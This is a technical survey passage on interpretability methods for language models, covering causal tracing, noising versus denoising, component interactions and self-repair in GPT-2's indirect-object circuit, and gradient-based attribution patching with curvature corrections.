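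In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer tokens reached 92.1% accuracy on common ones, while circuits from common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones, although the copying mechanism was apparently the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues attributed the gap to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. This result makes the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so size does not directly explain their failures, but they estimated noise by resampling test prompts, which leaves out variation from repeating the discovery. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. One would also expect a single mechanism for copying, so the Pythia result does not show that prompt families on richer tasks are illusory.

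### Causal tracing and windows of layers

The best-known example of pooling over layers comes from research on factual recall. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model processes facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". It has three steps.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it again after adding strong random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors that represent "Eiffel Tower" at the model's input. The probability of "Paris" falls.
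3. Repeat the noisy run, restore the clean MLP outputs at one token position in a window of adjacent layers, and record how much of the probability returns.

The effects were concentrated in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, so Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts there. Such a map does not necessarily predict where an edit will change a fact.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, checked how much of the peak came from the windows. In GPT-2 XL, they patched each MLP layer on its own and summed the effects of neighbouring layers, so that the value for layer 4 with a window of five was the sum of the separate effects of layers 2 to 6. Patching the layers in a window together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as these sums for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, so the effects of single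 layers do not simply add. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15.

Patching a window of layers together can give a higher peak, but it does not give finer resolution. A five-layer window is a row of the measurement matrix with five 1s, and the next window shares four of them. Suppose five neighbouring layers each have an effect of 0.04, for a sum of 0.20, and patching them together gives 1.75 times that, or 0.35. The extra 0.15 is an interaction that belongs to the group and not to any single layer. If effects added, subtracting neighbouring windows would give the difference between the layer that entered and the layer that left, but a large interaction makes that result wrong.

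Zhang and Nanda suggest two sources for the interaction. Restoring several layers together may stop corrupted information from passing through the layers in between, or the layers may jointly compute something that none of them can produce alone. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. A window can detect an effect that single-layer patches miss, but it locates that effect only to the window as a whole.

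### The corruption and the score

The shape of the map also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Instead of adding noise, the experimenter can replace the key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly stood out under replacement, and across window sizes the noise peaks were two to five times as high. Noise does not always exaggerate the peaks, since replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

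Their main objection to noise is that it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. They tested this on the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads of GPT-2 small put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under replacement, the heads behave the same way with the names exchanged. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the Name Movers brought back the full logit difference after replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. Some of what a noise-based map shows may therefore result from the noise disrupting the model. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer.

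Replacing activations with those from another prompt reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds components that handle the person but misses components that recognise a question about political leaders. Patching the latter changes nothing because their activations are nearly the same in both runs. In the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three Name Movers when they corrupted the repeated name, but nearly every method found all three when they corrupted the first mentions of both names.

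The choice of score can also hide an effect. Wang and colleagues had found that head 11.10 lowers the logit of the correct name. In the replacement experiment, the corrupted model gave that name a probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant below about −0.027. Head 11.10's effect on the probability was −0.022, so it went undetected, although it was clearly detected when the score was logit difference.

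For facts, the score also changed which token looked important. With replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. The claim that facts are processed at the last subject token therefore depends partly on measuring probability rather than logit difference.

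### Summing over token positions

In a map with one number per head or edge, that number is usually the sum of the effects at all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) identifies two errors that this causes. An edge with an effect of +1.0 at one position and −0.9 at another totals only 0.1 and drops out of the circuit. An edge with an effect of 0.1 at each of 15 positions totals 1.5 and outranks an edge with an effect of 1.0 at the only position that matters.

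They measured both errors on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges with and without each error. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while applying the same ranking method to different samples of prompts changed 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

To fix this, they score each edge separately at each position, including the edges through which a head reads from earlier positions. They tested the method on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. The new circuits were about as faithful as the old ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges, partly because the old method has to include each chosen edge at every position.

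Averaging scores separately at each position works directly only if all prompts have the same length and layout. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans that appear in the same order in every prompt, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They add up an edge's scores within each span, then average these sums over the prompts. A language model can write the labels, but the choice of spans affects the results. On the year task, one version put all four digits of the starting year in a single span, and its small circuits were less faithful. When the researchers also told the language model which tokens had large gradients, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as human experts had done.

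The 75 copying circuits pool positions in the usual way, so any specialisation by position was outside what Bayat Makou and colleagues could detect.

### Effects spread along a sequence

Patching positions separately can also miss effects that need a patch covering many positions. In *LOCUS*, Huang (2026) studied Janus-Pro-7B, which generates an image as a sequence of 576 tokens, row by row on a 24 × 24 grid. Using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car", Huang copied the model's internal states from one run into the other over a chosen stretch of image tokens. Huang then counted how often the attribute in the picture changed to match the prompt from the first run.

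| Attribute | Pairs | Copying the whole sequence | Copying only the start of the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 24 | 96% | 8% |
| Size | 22 | 77% | 14% |
| Material | 23 | 91% | 0% |

A researcher who patched only the start would conclude that the model's states have almost no influence on colour. The result for size is less certain than the others, since copying states from a pair that differed in another attribute still changed the apparent size in 45% of cases. The same control changed colour in 21% of cases and material in 17%. Huang attributes the high rate for size to noisy judgements by the separate image-and-text model that assessed it.

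The layout of a picture settles earlier than the appearance of its objects. The object count changed in half of the pairs once the copied stretch reached 48 tokens, and the objects' position once it reached 84, compared with 163 to 232 tokens for size, colour and material. The count and position figures rest on only eight and three pairs, but position also settled before colour in a larger test on another image generator, LlamaGen-XL. A short patch at the start can therefore reveal effects on layout but will mostly miss effects on appearance.

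Huang also copied one band of four rows at a time, for objects at different heights in the picture. The most effective band changed the colour in 37% of pairs, and bands in the bottom eight rows never changed it. Copying everything except one band lowered the success rate by at most 13 percentage points. Each band looks fairly unimportant in both tests, although copying the bands together nearly always changes the colour. This is partly because the measure counts only complete changes, so a patch that moves a car halfway from blue to red counts as zero, and partly because the remaining bands can usually make up for a missing one. Lengthening the patch step by step, as Huang did, shows how much of the sequence must be patched to produce an effect, which a map of equally small patches cannot show.

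## Why does changing one component at a time miss structure?

In Huang's image experiment, copying a single band of rows usually left the colour unchanged, while copying the whole sequence nearly always changed it. Smaller bands or more prompts would not close this gap, because it comes from what the bands do together. For two groups of components A and B, such an interaction can be written as

I(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

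If I is large, a map of single-component effects is incomplete even when every value in it is exact.

Consider two components. Let a and b record how far a patch moves each of them, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full patch), and suppose that the score changes by

f(a, b) = x₁a + x₂b + Γab.

Suppose patching two components changes the score by x₁a + x₂b + Γab, where a and b go from 0 (unpatched) to 1 (patched). Patching the first component alone changes the score by x₁, patching the second alone changes it by x₂, and patching both changes it by x₁ + x₂ + Γ, so the interaction is Γ. If x₁ and x₂ are 0 and Γ is 2, each single patch changes the score by 0, because the other factor in the product ab is 0. The gradients with respect to a and b are x₁ + Γb and x₂ + Γa, which are also 0 at the starting point. Activation patching and attribution patching therefore both assign 0 to each component, although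 patching the pair changes the score by 2.

Erramilli proves that, in general, if two components have no first-order effect, gradients and single-component first-order measurements are the same whether or not the two interact. Collecting more of these measurements does not reveal the interaction. In the equation y = Ax + w, A needs a separate column for the product ab that is non-zero only for experiments that change both components. Without that column, the interaction becomes part of the error w.

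### The interactions in the indirect-object task

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains three Name Movers, two Negative Name Movers, and eight Backup Name Movers, which matter most when the Name Movers are missing. The Negative Name Movers lower the score of names that earlier heads have copied, which is known as copy suppression. This may improve the model's calibration on ordinary text, but it works against the right answer in this task.

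Erramilli removed these groups separately and together, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts of the same template (mean ablation). The table gives the resulting fall in the logit difference, so a negative number means the difference rose in favour of the right name. The first row comes from one prompt template, and the second is an average over eight prompt conditions.

| Groups removed | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both together | Interaction |
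| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name Movers, Backup Name Movers | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.813 | 1.869 | 1.06 |
| Name Movers, Negative Name Movers | 0.304 | −2.270 | −1.966 | −0.136 | 1.83 |

In the first row, removing both groups together lowers the logit difference by more than twice the sum of their separate effects. If the model had favoured Bob by 1.5 logits, the separate effects would predict that Bob still led by about 0.69, but Alice would actually lead by 0.37.

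In the second row, removing the Negative Name Movers from an intact model raises the logit difference by 2.270. Removing them after the Name Movers are gone raises it by only 0.440, because they have much less to suppress when the Name Movers no longer copy the name. Removing both groups raises it by a net 0.136.

The interaction between Name Movers and Negative Name Movers was the largest of the three pairwise interactions in all eight conditions, and it stayed the largest when Erramilli replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages. When all three groups are removed, the separate effects and pairwise interactions leave 0.319 of the fall unexplained, or 0.601 when the outputs are replaced with zeros.

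Erramilli also tested whether the interactions help predict new experiments, using 240 combinations of removed heads on one template. Each model was fitted on some combinations and scored on the others. A model with separate effects for the three groups had an R² of 0.752. Adding the term for Name Movers and Negative Name Movers raised this to 0.887, while adding the backup term instead raised it only to 0.774. The backup interaction is large, but its term improves prediction less because few of the combinations remove nearly all of both groups, which is where the backup effect is strongest.

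These tests took little compute because the groups were known in advance. If the groups are unknown, a search has to cover every pair. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 680 million pairs of neurons, so testing each pair is feasible only for heads. Covering the neuron pairs would require a design that can recover the pair terms from far fewer runs.

### Noising and denoising

Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda use a behaviour that depends on two components, A and B, to explain why the two methods can give different results.

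| Experiment | Behaviour needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoise A alone | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| Noise A alone | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |

If the behaviour needs both components (an AND gate), restoring one of them (denoising) leaves the other corrupted, so the behaviour does not return. If either component is enough (an OR gate), corrupting one of them (noising) leaves the other working, so the behaviour persists. Denoising one component at a time therefore misses AND gates, and noising one at a time misses OR gates, although every patch in the table is exact.

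Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn the disagreement into a measurement. Write Y for the score in each of four runs. The noising effect is Y(clean) − Y(noised), the denoising effect is Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted), and the first minus the second is

Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted).

Subtracting one map from the other gives the interaction between the patched component and the rest of the network, but it does not identify which other components are involved.

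For GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompt names three different people. Head 9.9, a Name Mover, has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.575, but its noising effect is 0.294, which ranks twelfth. All nine heads that detect the repeated name rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one does by denoising effect, because restoring one detector does little in a prompt that has no repeated name for the others to process.

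The two maps agree when the prompts are very similar. The rank correlation between them, where 1 means the same order, was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task whose prompts differ in one word. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. With three different names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. The interaction shrinks when the corruption barely changes the activations, and it also depends on how curved the downstream computation is. Maps that agree can still be incomplete. With swapped names, noising would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, out of the top 26.

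Large groups of heads interact too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the circuit found by Wang and colleagues, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by 4.75, but when they noised all 144 heads it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised. Whether these heads are useful depends on the state of the circuit, so no single number per head can describe their effect.

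The same problem affects automatic circuit discovery, which mostly relies on noising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a search for the smallest faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate and so drops the alternatives. They ran three discovery methods on GPT-2 small, using both noising and denoising. On the indirect-object task, they classed edges found only by noising as parts of AND gates and edges found only by denoising as parts of OR gates. Removing one edge of a supposed OR gate had little effect on the output, as expected of an OR gate. Most of these gates joined edges from heads with the same function.

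Circuits found by combining noising and denoising were about as faithful as circuits of equal size found by noising alone, but removing them from the model did more damage. A circuit can therefore lack a backup component and still score well on faithfulness. The combined circuits also varied less between runs, which is consistent with Bayat Makou and colleagues' suspicion that redundancy made their copying circuits unstable. If one of the two searches returns many more edges than the other, ordinary additive edges get labelled as gates.

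### Backup and self-repair

Later components tend to make up for the loss of an earlier one, which makes the earlier one look less important. This is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which self-repair recovered about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only the remaining 30%.

Testing heads after removing the main ones can reveal backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks each head in GPT-2 small by how much its effect grows after the three Name Mover heads are removed. A randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94 under this method, compared with 0.60 under ordinary single-head ablation and 0.5 for guessing.

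The heads called "backup" behave quite differently from one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present. Removing the Name Movers raises the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 without them, the largest change they report for any backup head. Much of the repair thus seems to come from a head that no longer lowers the logit difference.

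This can happen without any component switching on. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score, and a later component reads that contribution and subtracts 0.8 of it, leaving a total of 0.2. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 0.2 because the subtraction disappears too, so ablation misses four-fifths of the component's direct contribution. Removing the second component raises the score by 0.8, and removing both lowers it by 0.2. The interaction is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.8, the same pattern as the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers.

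*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair is generally a gradual response already present in the intact model, rather than one triggered by damage. The paper studies four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved them in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, and vice versa, measuring each later unit's contribution at every step. If a unit responded only to damage, its contribution would stay constant and then change abruptly. The contributions instead changed roughly linearly, starting from the intact model. Of 81 later units, 52 worked against the main neurons, 16 reinforced them and 13 showed no reliable slope.

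The straight line is an approximation. Fitted to three steps, it predicted two intermediate steps with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, but a curve through the same three points did better. The response also levelled off beyond the range of natural values. The researchers had selected units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

The result carried over to the indirect-object task, where seven of the ten later heads followed the line, all of them opposing the Name Movers. Negative Name Mover 10.7 had a slope seven times that of head 11.2, the next largest. Ahmad and colleagues also found that mean ablation removes a different amount of signal from each prompt. For head 9.6, the mean fell outside the range spanned by the two matched prompts in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. The size of an interaction therefore depends partly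 on how the experimenter removes the component.

Components also oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of around −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 exactly opposite). When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the later addition depends directly on the earlier one. The later layer cancels some directions almost completely and amplifies others. An effect measured at the end of the network is therefore what remains after such corrections. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it does not explain the indirect-object results. The researchers also measured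 the directions of the additions, not their effect on any particular answer.

Not every circuit has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four models represent whether something is alive. The study removed the circuit found by its first search, then searched the remaining edges for a replacement and found almost nothing in any of the models. The second search could miss a backup spread over very many edges or one that works only on other kinds of prompt.

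### When separate effects are enough

In some computations, components don't interact, so changing them one at a time misses no interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 programs compiled into transformers with Tracr and found essentially no interaction between a component and the rest of the network in 99 of them. Researchers use such programs to test localisation methods, so a method can do well on these tests and still fail on a trained model with backup components.

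An additive map can also be enough for a trained model. Erramilli measured whether Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was more likely to begin a reply with a refusal or with compliance. The components were eight directions in activation space, one in each of eight layers, that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Erramilli moved the activations along many combinations of these directions and fitted two models to the results, one additive and one that also included all 28 products of two directions. On 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts, at a strength not used in the fitting, the additive model reached an R² of 0.983 after calibration for the strength of the change. The model with products reached 0.984, with a slightly larger average error.

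The 95% interval for the improvement in average error runs from −3.6% to +5.7%, so a modest benefit from pair terms remains possible. The experiment also did not test whether Qwen's attention heads compensate for one another, because it moved the activations along eight chosen directions and did not remove any heads. However, the separate effects were enough to predict how those directions change the tendency to refuse.

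## How much detail does the gradient shortcut lose?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues made their maps of GPT-2 small by running the network again for every change. Attribution patching estimates the effects of those changes from a gradient instead, and researchers accept the resulting error because the method makes fine-grained maps practical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations, one per neuron and token position, when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla reads a 1,024-token prompt. Activation patching would need a run for each activation, while attribution patching needs three passes in all.

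They recommend using the estimates as a filter, ranking the components by estimated effect and then patching them exactly, starting from the top. An overestimate then wastes one run, but a severe underestimate can leave a component out of the map.

### The estimate and its error

Let a be a component's activation in the run that the experimenter patches, and let δ be the change that the patch makes to it. M(a) is the score as a function of this activation, with the prompt and the earlier computation held fixed. The exact effect of the patch is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). Taylor's theorem splits it into three parts:

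Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The gradient ∇M lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. Attribution patching uses ∇M · δ as its estimate, so the other two terms are the error.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for number i changes as number j moves. The expression δᵀHδ multiplies each entry by δᵢ and δⱼ and sums the results to get the curvature of the score in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ contains all higher-order effects. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the patch, then Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6 in size, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. Halving the patch therefore halves the estimate, divides the curvature term by four and divides the limit on the remainder by eight.

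*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attention head multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the same input X. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, their product is 20X². Patching X from 3 to 0 changes the product from 180 to 0, an effect of −180. The slope at X = 3 is 120, so the gradient estimate is 120 × (−3) = −360, twice the true effect. The second derivative is 40, so the curvature term is ½ × 40 × 9 = +180. Adding this term to the gradient estimate gives exactly −180, because a quadratic function has no higher-order terms.

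### Flat regions and saturated attention

The gradient estimate fails badly when the patch starts where the network's response is nearly flat. GPT-2's neurons pass their input through a function called GELU, whose slope is only 0.0008 at an input of −0.75. If a patch moves the input from −0.75 to 2, the neuron's output rises by 2.12, from −0.17 to 1.95, but the gradient estimate of that rise is 0.002.

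Attention has a similar problem. A head computes a score for each position and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, using a function called softmax. When one position has nearly all the weight, small changes to its score barely affect the weights. Suppose there are two positions and the first one's score is 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers this score by 8 reduces the weight to 0.119, a change of −0.88, but the gradient estimate is −0.02. For the reverse patch, which starts from a weight of 0.119, the estimate is 0.84, close to the true change of 0.88. The same pair of prompts can therefore give a good or a useless estimate, depending on which run supplies the gradient.

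Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the queries and keys of the model Pythia-12B, where attribution patching gave low ranks to components with large exact effects. Their fix computes the attention weights exactly after each patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it would start from the true change of −0.88. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less extra computation than two forward passes.

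### Effects that cancel

When a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers have opposite signs, a modest error in one of them can reduce the estimated total to zero. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the effect through layer 9 is −0.80, for a total of +0.20. If the gradient overstates the size of the effect through layer 9 by a quarter, the estimate is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 and the component disappears from the ranking.

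Kramár and colleagues' second change, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then sums the absolute values of the results and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example, blocking layer 9 gives an estimate of 1.00 and every other pass gives 0, so in a 12-layer model the final score is 1.00/11 = 0.09. That is less than half of the true effect, but enough to rank the component above those with no effect. The method needs one extra backward pass per layer and discards the sign of the effect.

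The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is mixed. For the three neurons or MLP nodes whose rank GradDrop improved most, the ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The two high ratios fit the explanation, but the third component had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain its miss.

These two changes make up AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues also added a check for effects it still misses. The experimenter runs exact activation patching on random groups of the low-ranked components, and the results give a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be.

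### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Later methods keep the single backward pass but change how it handles the non-linear steps. Edin and colleagues started from a case in which even exact patching of single components misleads. Suppose that a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that carry the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Only removing both changes the output. They named this attention self-repair and proved that it makes the gradient vanish. The slope of the output with respect to the score of position j is

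sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. If all positions with a sizeable weight contribute the same information, every difference gⱼ − gₖ that counts is zero.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) flattens the attention weights during the backward pass only. For example, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third position then counts for more, and the sum is no longer close to zero. GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities, which corrects the −360 in the query-key example to −180.

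The flattened gradient estimates what would happen if several attention scores changed at once, not the effect of a single patch. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that which of these to estimate depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change together. One measure on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is how much of a model's performance the selected circuits restore. On this measure, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching on edges and 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients, which averages gradients taken at several points between two inputs. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the sign of each edge's effect, GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients.

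Flattening the weights usually contributed the least of the three changes. GIM scored 0.59 in a test of identifying which input words mattered to Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no questions. It scored 0.53 without the flattening, 0.37 without the constant scaling factor, and 0.09 without the halving.

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to single components. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through a network by assigning shares of it to earlier components. For a GELU neuron, the coefficient is the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. At an input of −0.75 this ratio is 0.23, so in the earlier example RelP estimates a rise of 0.62. The true rise is 2.12, but the neuron no longer looks inert. RelP also holds the layer normalisation factor constant and halves the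 coefficients for products.

They compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The table gives the correlation with the exact effects for five of their eight models, where 1 is perfect agreement up to scale.

| Model | MLP, gradient | MLP, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
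| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP improves on the plain gradient most for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block acts as an extension of the input encoding, and a linear approximation of it is poor. The improvement is smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 small RelP is slightly worse than the plain gradient for them. In Qwen2-7B, the largest Qwen model in the test, no correlation exceeds 0.622, so a map from RelP would still misplace many effects. Correlation also doesn't measure overall scale, so a map whose values were all double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

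### Where the curvature comes from

The query-key fix in AtP\* corrects for the non-linear step next to the patched component. It seems natural to do the same for neurons by adding ½f″δ², the curvature term for the activation function f alone. For the GELU neuron that moved from −0.75 to 2, this raises the estimate from 0.002 to 1.64, compared with a true change of 2.12.

The repair fails in a full network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares the curvature of the neuron's own function with the curvature of the score through the whole downstream network. In three model families, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting with f″ produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the many later layers the patched value passes through. They argue that most of these steps are close to linear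 and pass on little of the neuron's own curvature, while interactions between later layers add curvature that no calculation at the neuron can include.

They count both AtP\* and GIM as local fixes. The label fits AtP\*'s query-key fix better than it fits GIM, which changes the backward pass through every later attention block.

### A reliability score and a second-order correction

The curvature term in the Taylor expansion already refers to the whole network, so it can serve both as a warning and as a correction. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

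R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

R equals the relative error of attribution patching, up to the higher-order remainder. Curvature barely changes the estimate when R is small, but can double or cancel it when R is near 1.

A Hessian-vector product, which measures how the gradient changes along one chosen direction, is enough to compute R. It takes little compute and avoids building the full Hessian, which would have about 590,000 entries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small at a single position. Computing R this way takes three steps.

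1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient ∇M, and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ, which gives a single number, and run a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ.
3. Multiply Hδ by δ and halve the result. Adding this to the first-order estimate gives the corrected estimate.

The whole procedure costs about three times as much as one backward pass. (Erramilli uses the same product to find pairs of interacting components.)

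The correction partly recovers the effect of head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names in the indirect-object task. The head's exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the exact effect, and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score, (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, is a clear warning that the original estimate was unreliable.

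Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a high R. On 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. R separated good from bad estimates much better once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects.

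R already contains the curvature term, so computing R for a component also gives its one-step correction, except for the sign, which the absolute value removes. Flagging therefore saves computation only if the flagged components then receive a treatment that needs more computation, such as an exact patch or a correction in several steps.

Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that computes many corrections in one pass. It moves all components at once and takes each component's share of Hδ. By the definition of the product, this share includes the curvature between that component and all the others, which plays no part in a single patch. Computing a separate product for each component avoids this mixing but needs more backward passes.

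### Correcting in several steps

A single correction assumes that the curvature at the start of the patch holds along its whole length. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and a new curvature term at the start of each. Each step is K times shorter, so the limit on its remainder is K³ times smaller. There are K steps, so the total is at most

L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²).

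Five steps reduce this limit by a factor of 25.

The next table shows the errors on the indirect-object, year and fact-completion tasks. The error is how far the estimate is from the exact effect, averaged over the five components with the largest exact effects and given as a percentage of the range of all exact effects.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
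| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Later year | Gemma-2-2B | 7.41 | 0.62 | not measured |
| Later year | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
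| Later year | Pythia-410M | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |

On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction cut the error by 82%, from 19.78 to 3.54. Ten-step integrated gradients, applied to each head separately, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model of this size, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction. On the nine tasks with smaller models, the five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients took the same amount of compute. They tied on seven tasks, and the correction did better on the other two.

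These gains depend on which components are measured. Over all attention heads, the median error fell by 72 to 90%, but most heads have small effects. For neuron inputs, it fell by 56 to 67%. For neuron outputs, it fell by only 2 to 7%, because attribution patching was already accurate there, with median errors of about 4 to 6%.

### Where the correction fails

On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, from 22.34 to 47.48. The patch changes the activations so much that the curvature at its start poorly predicts the curvature further along, and the correction overshoots. Using three or more steps restores stability, but the error with five steps is still 18.03.

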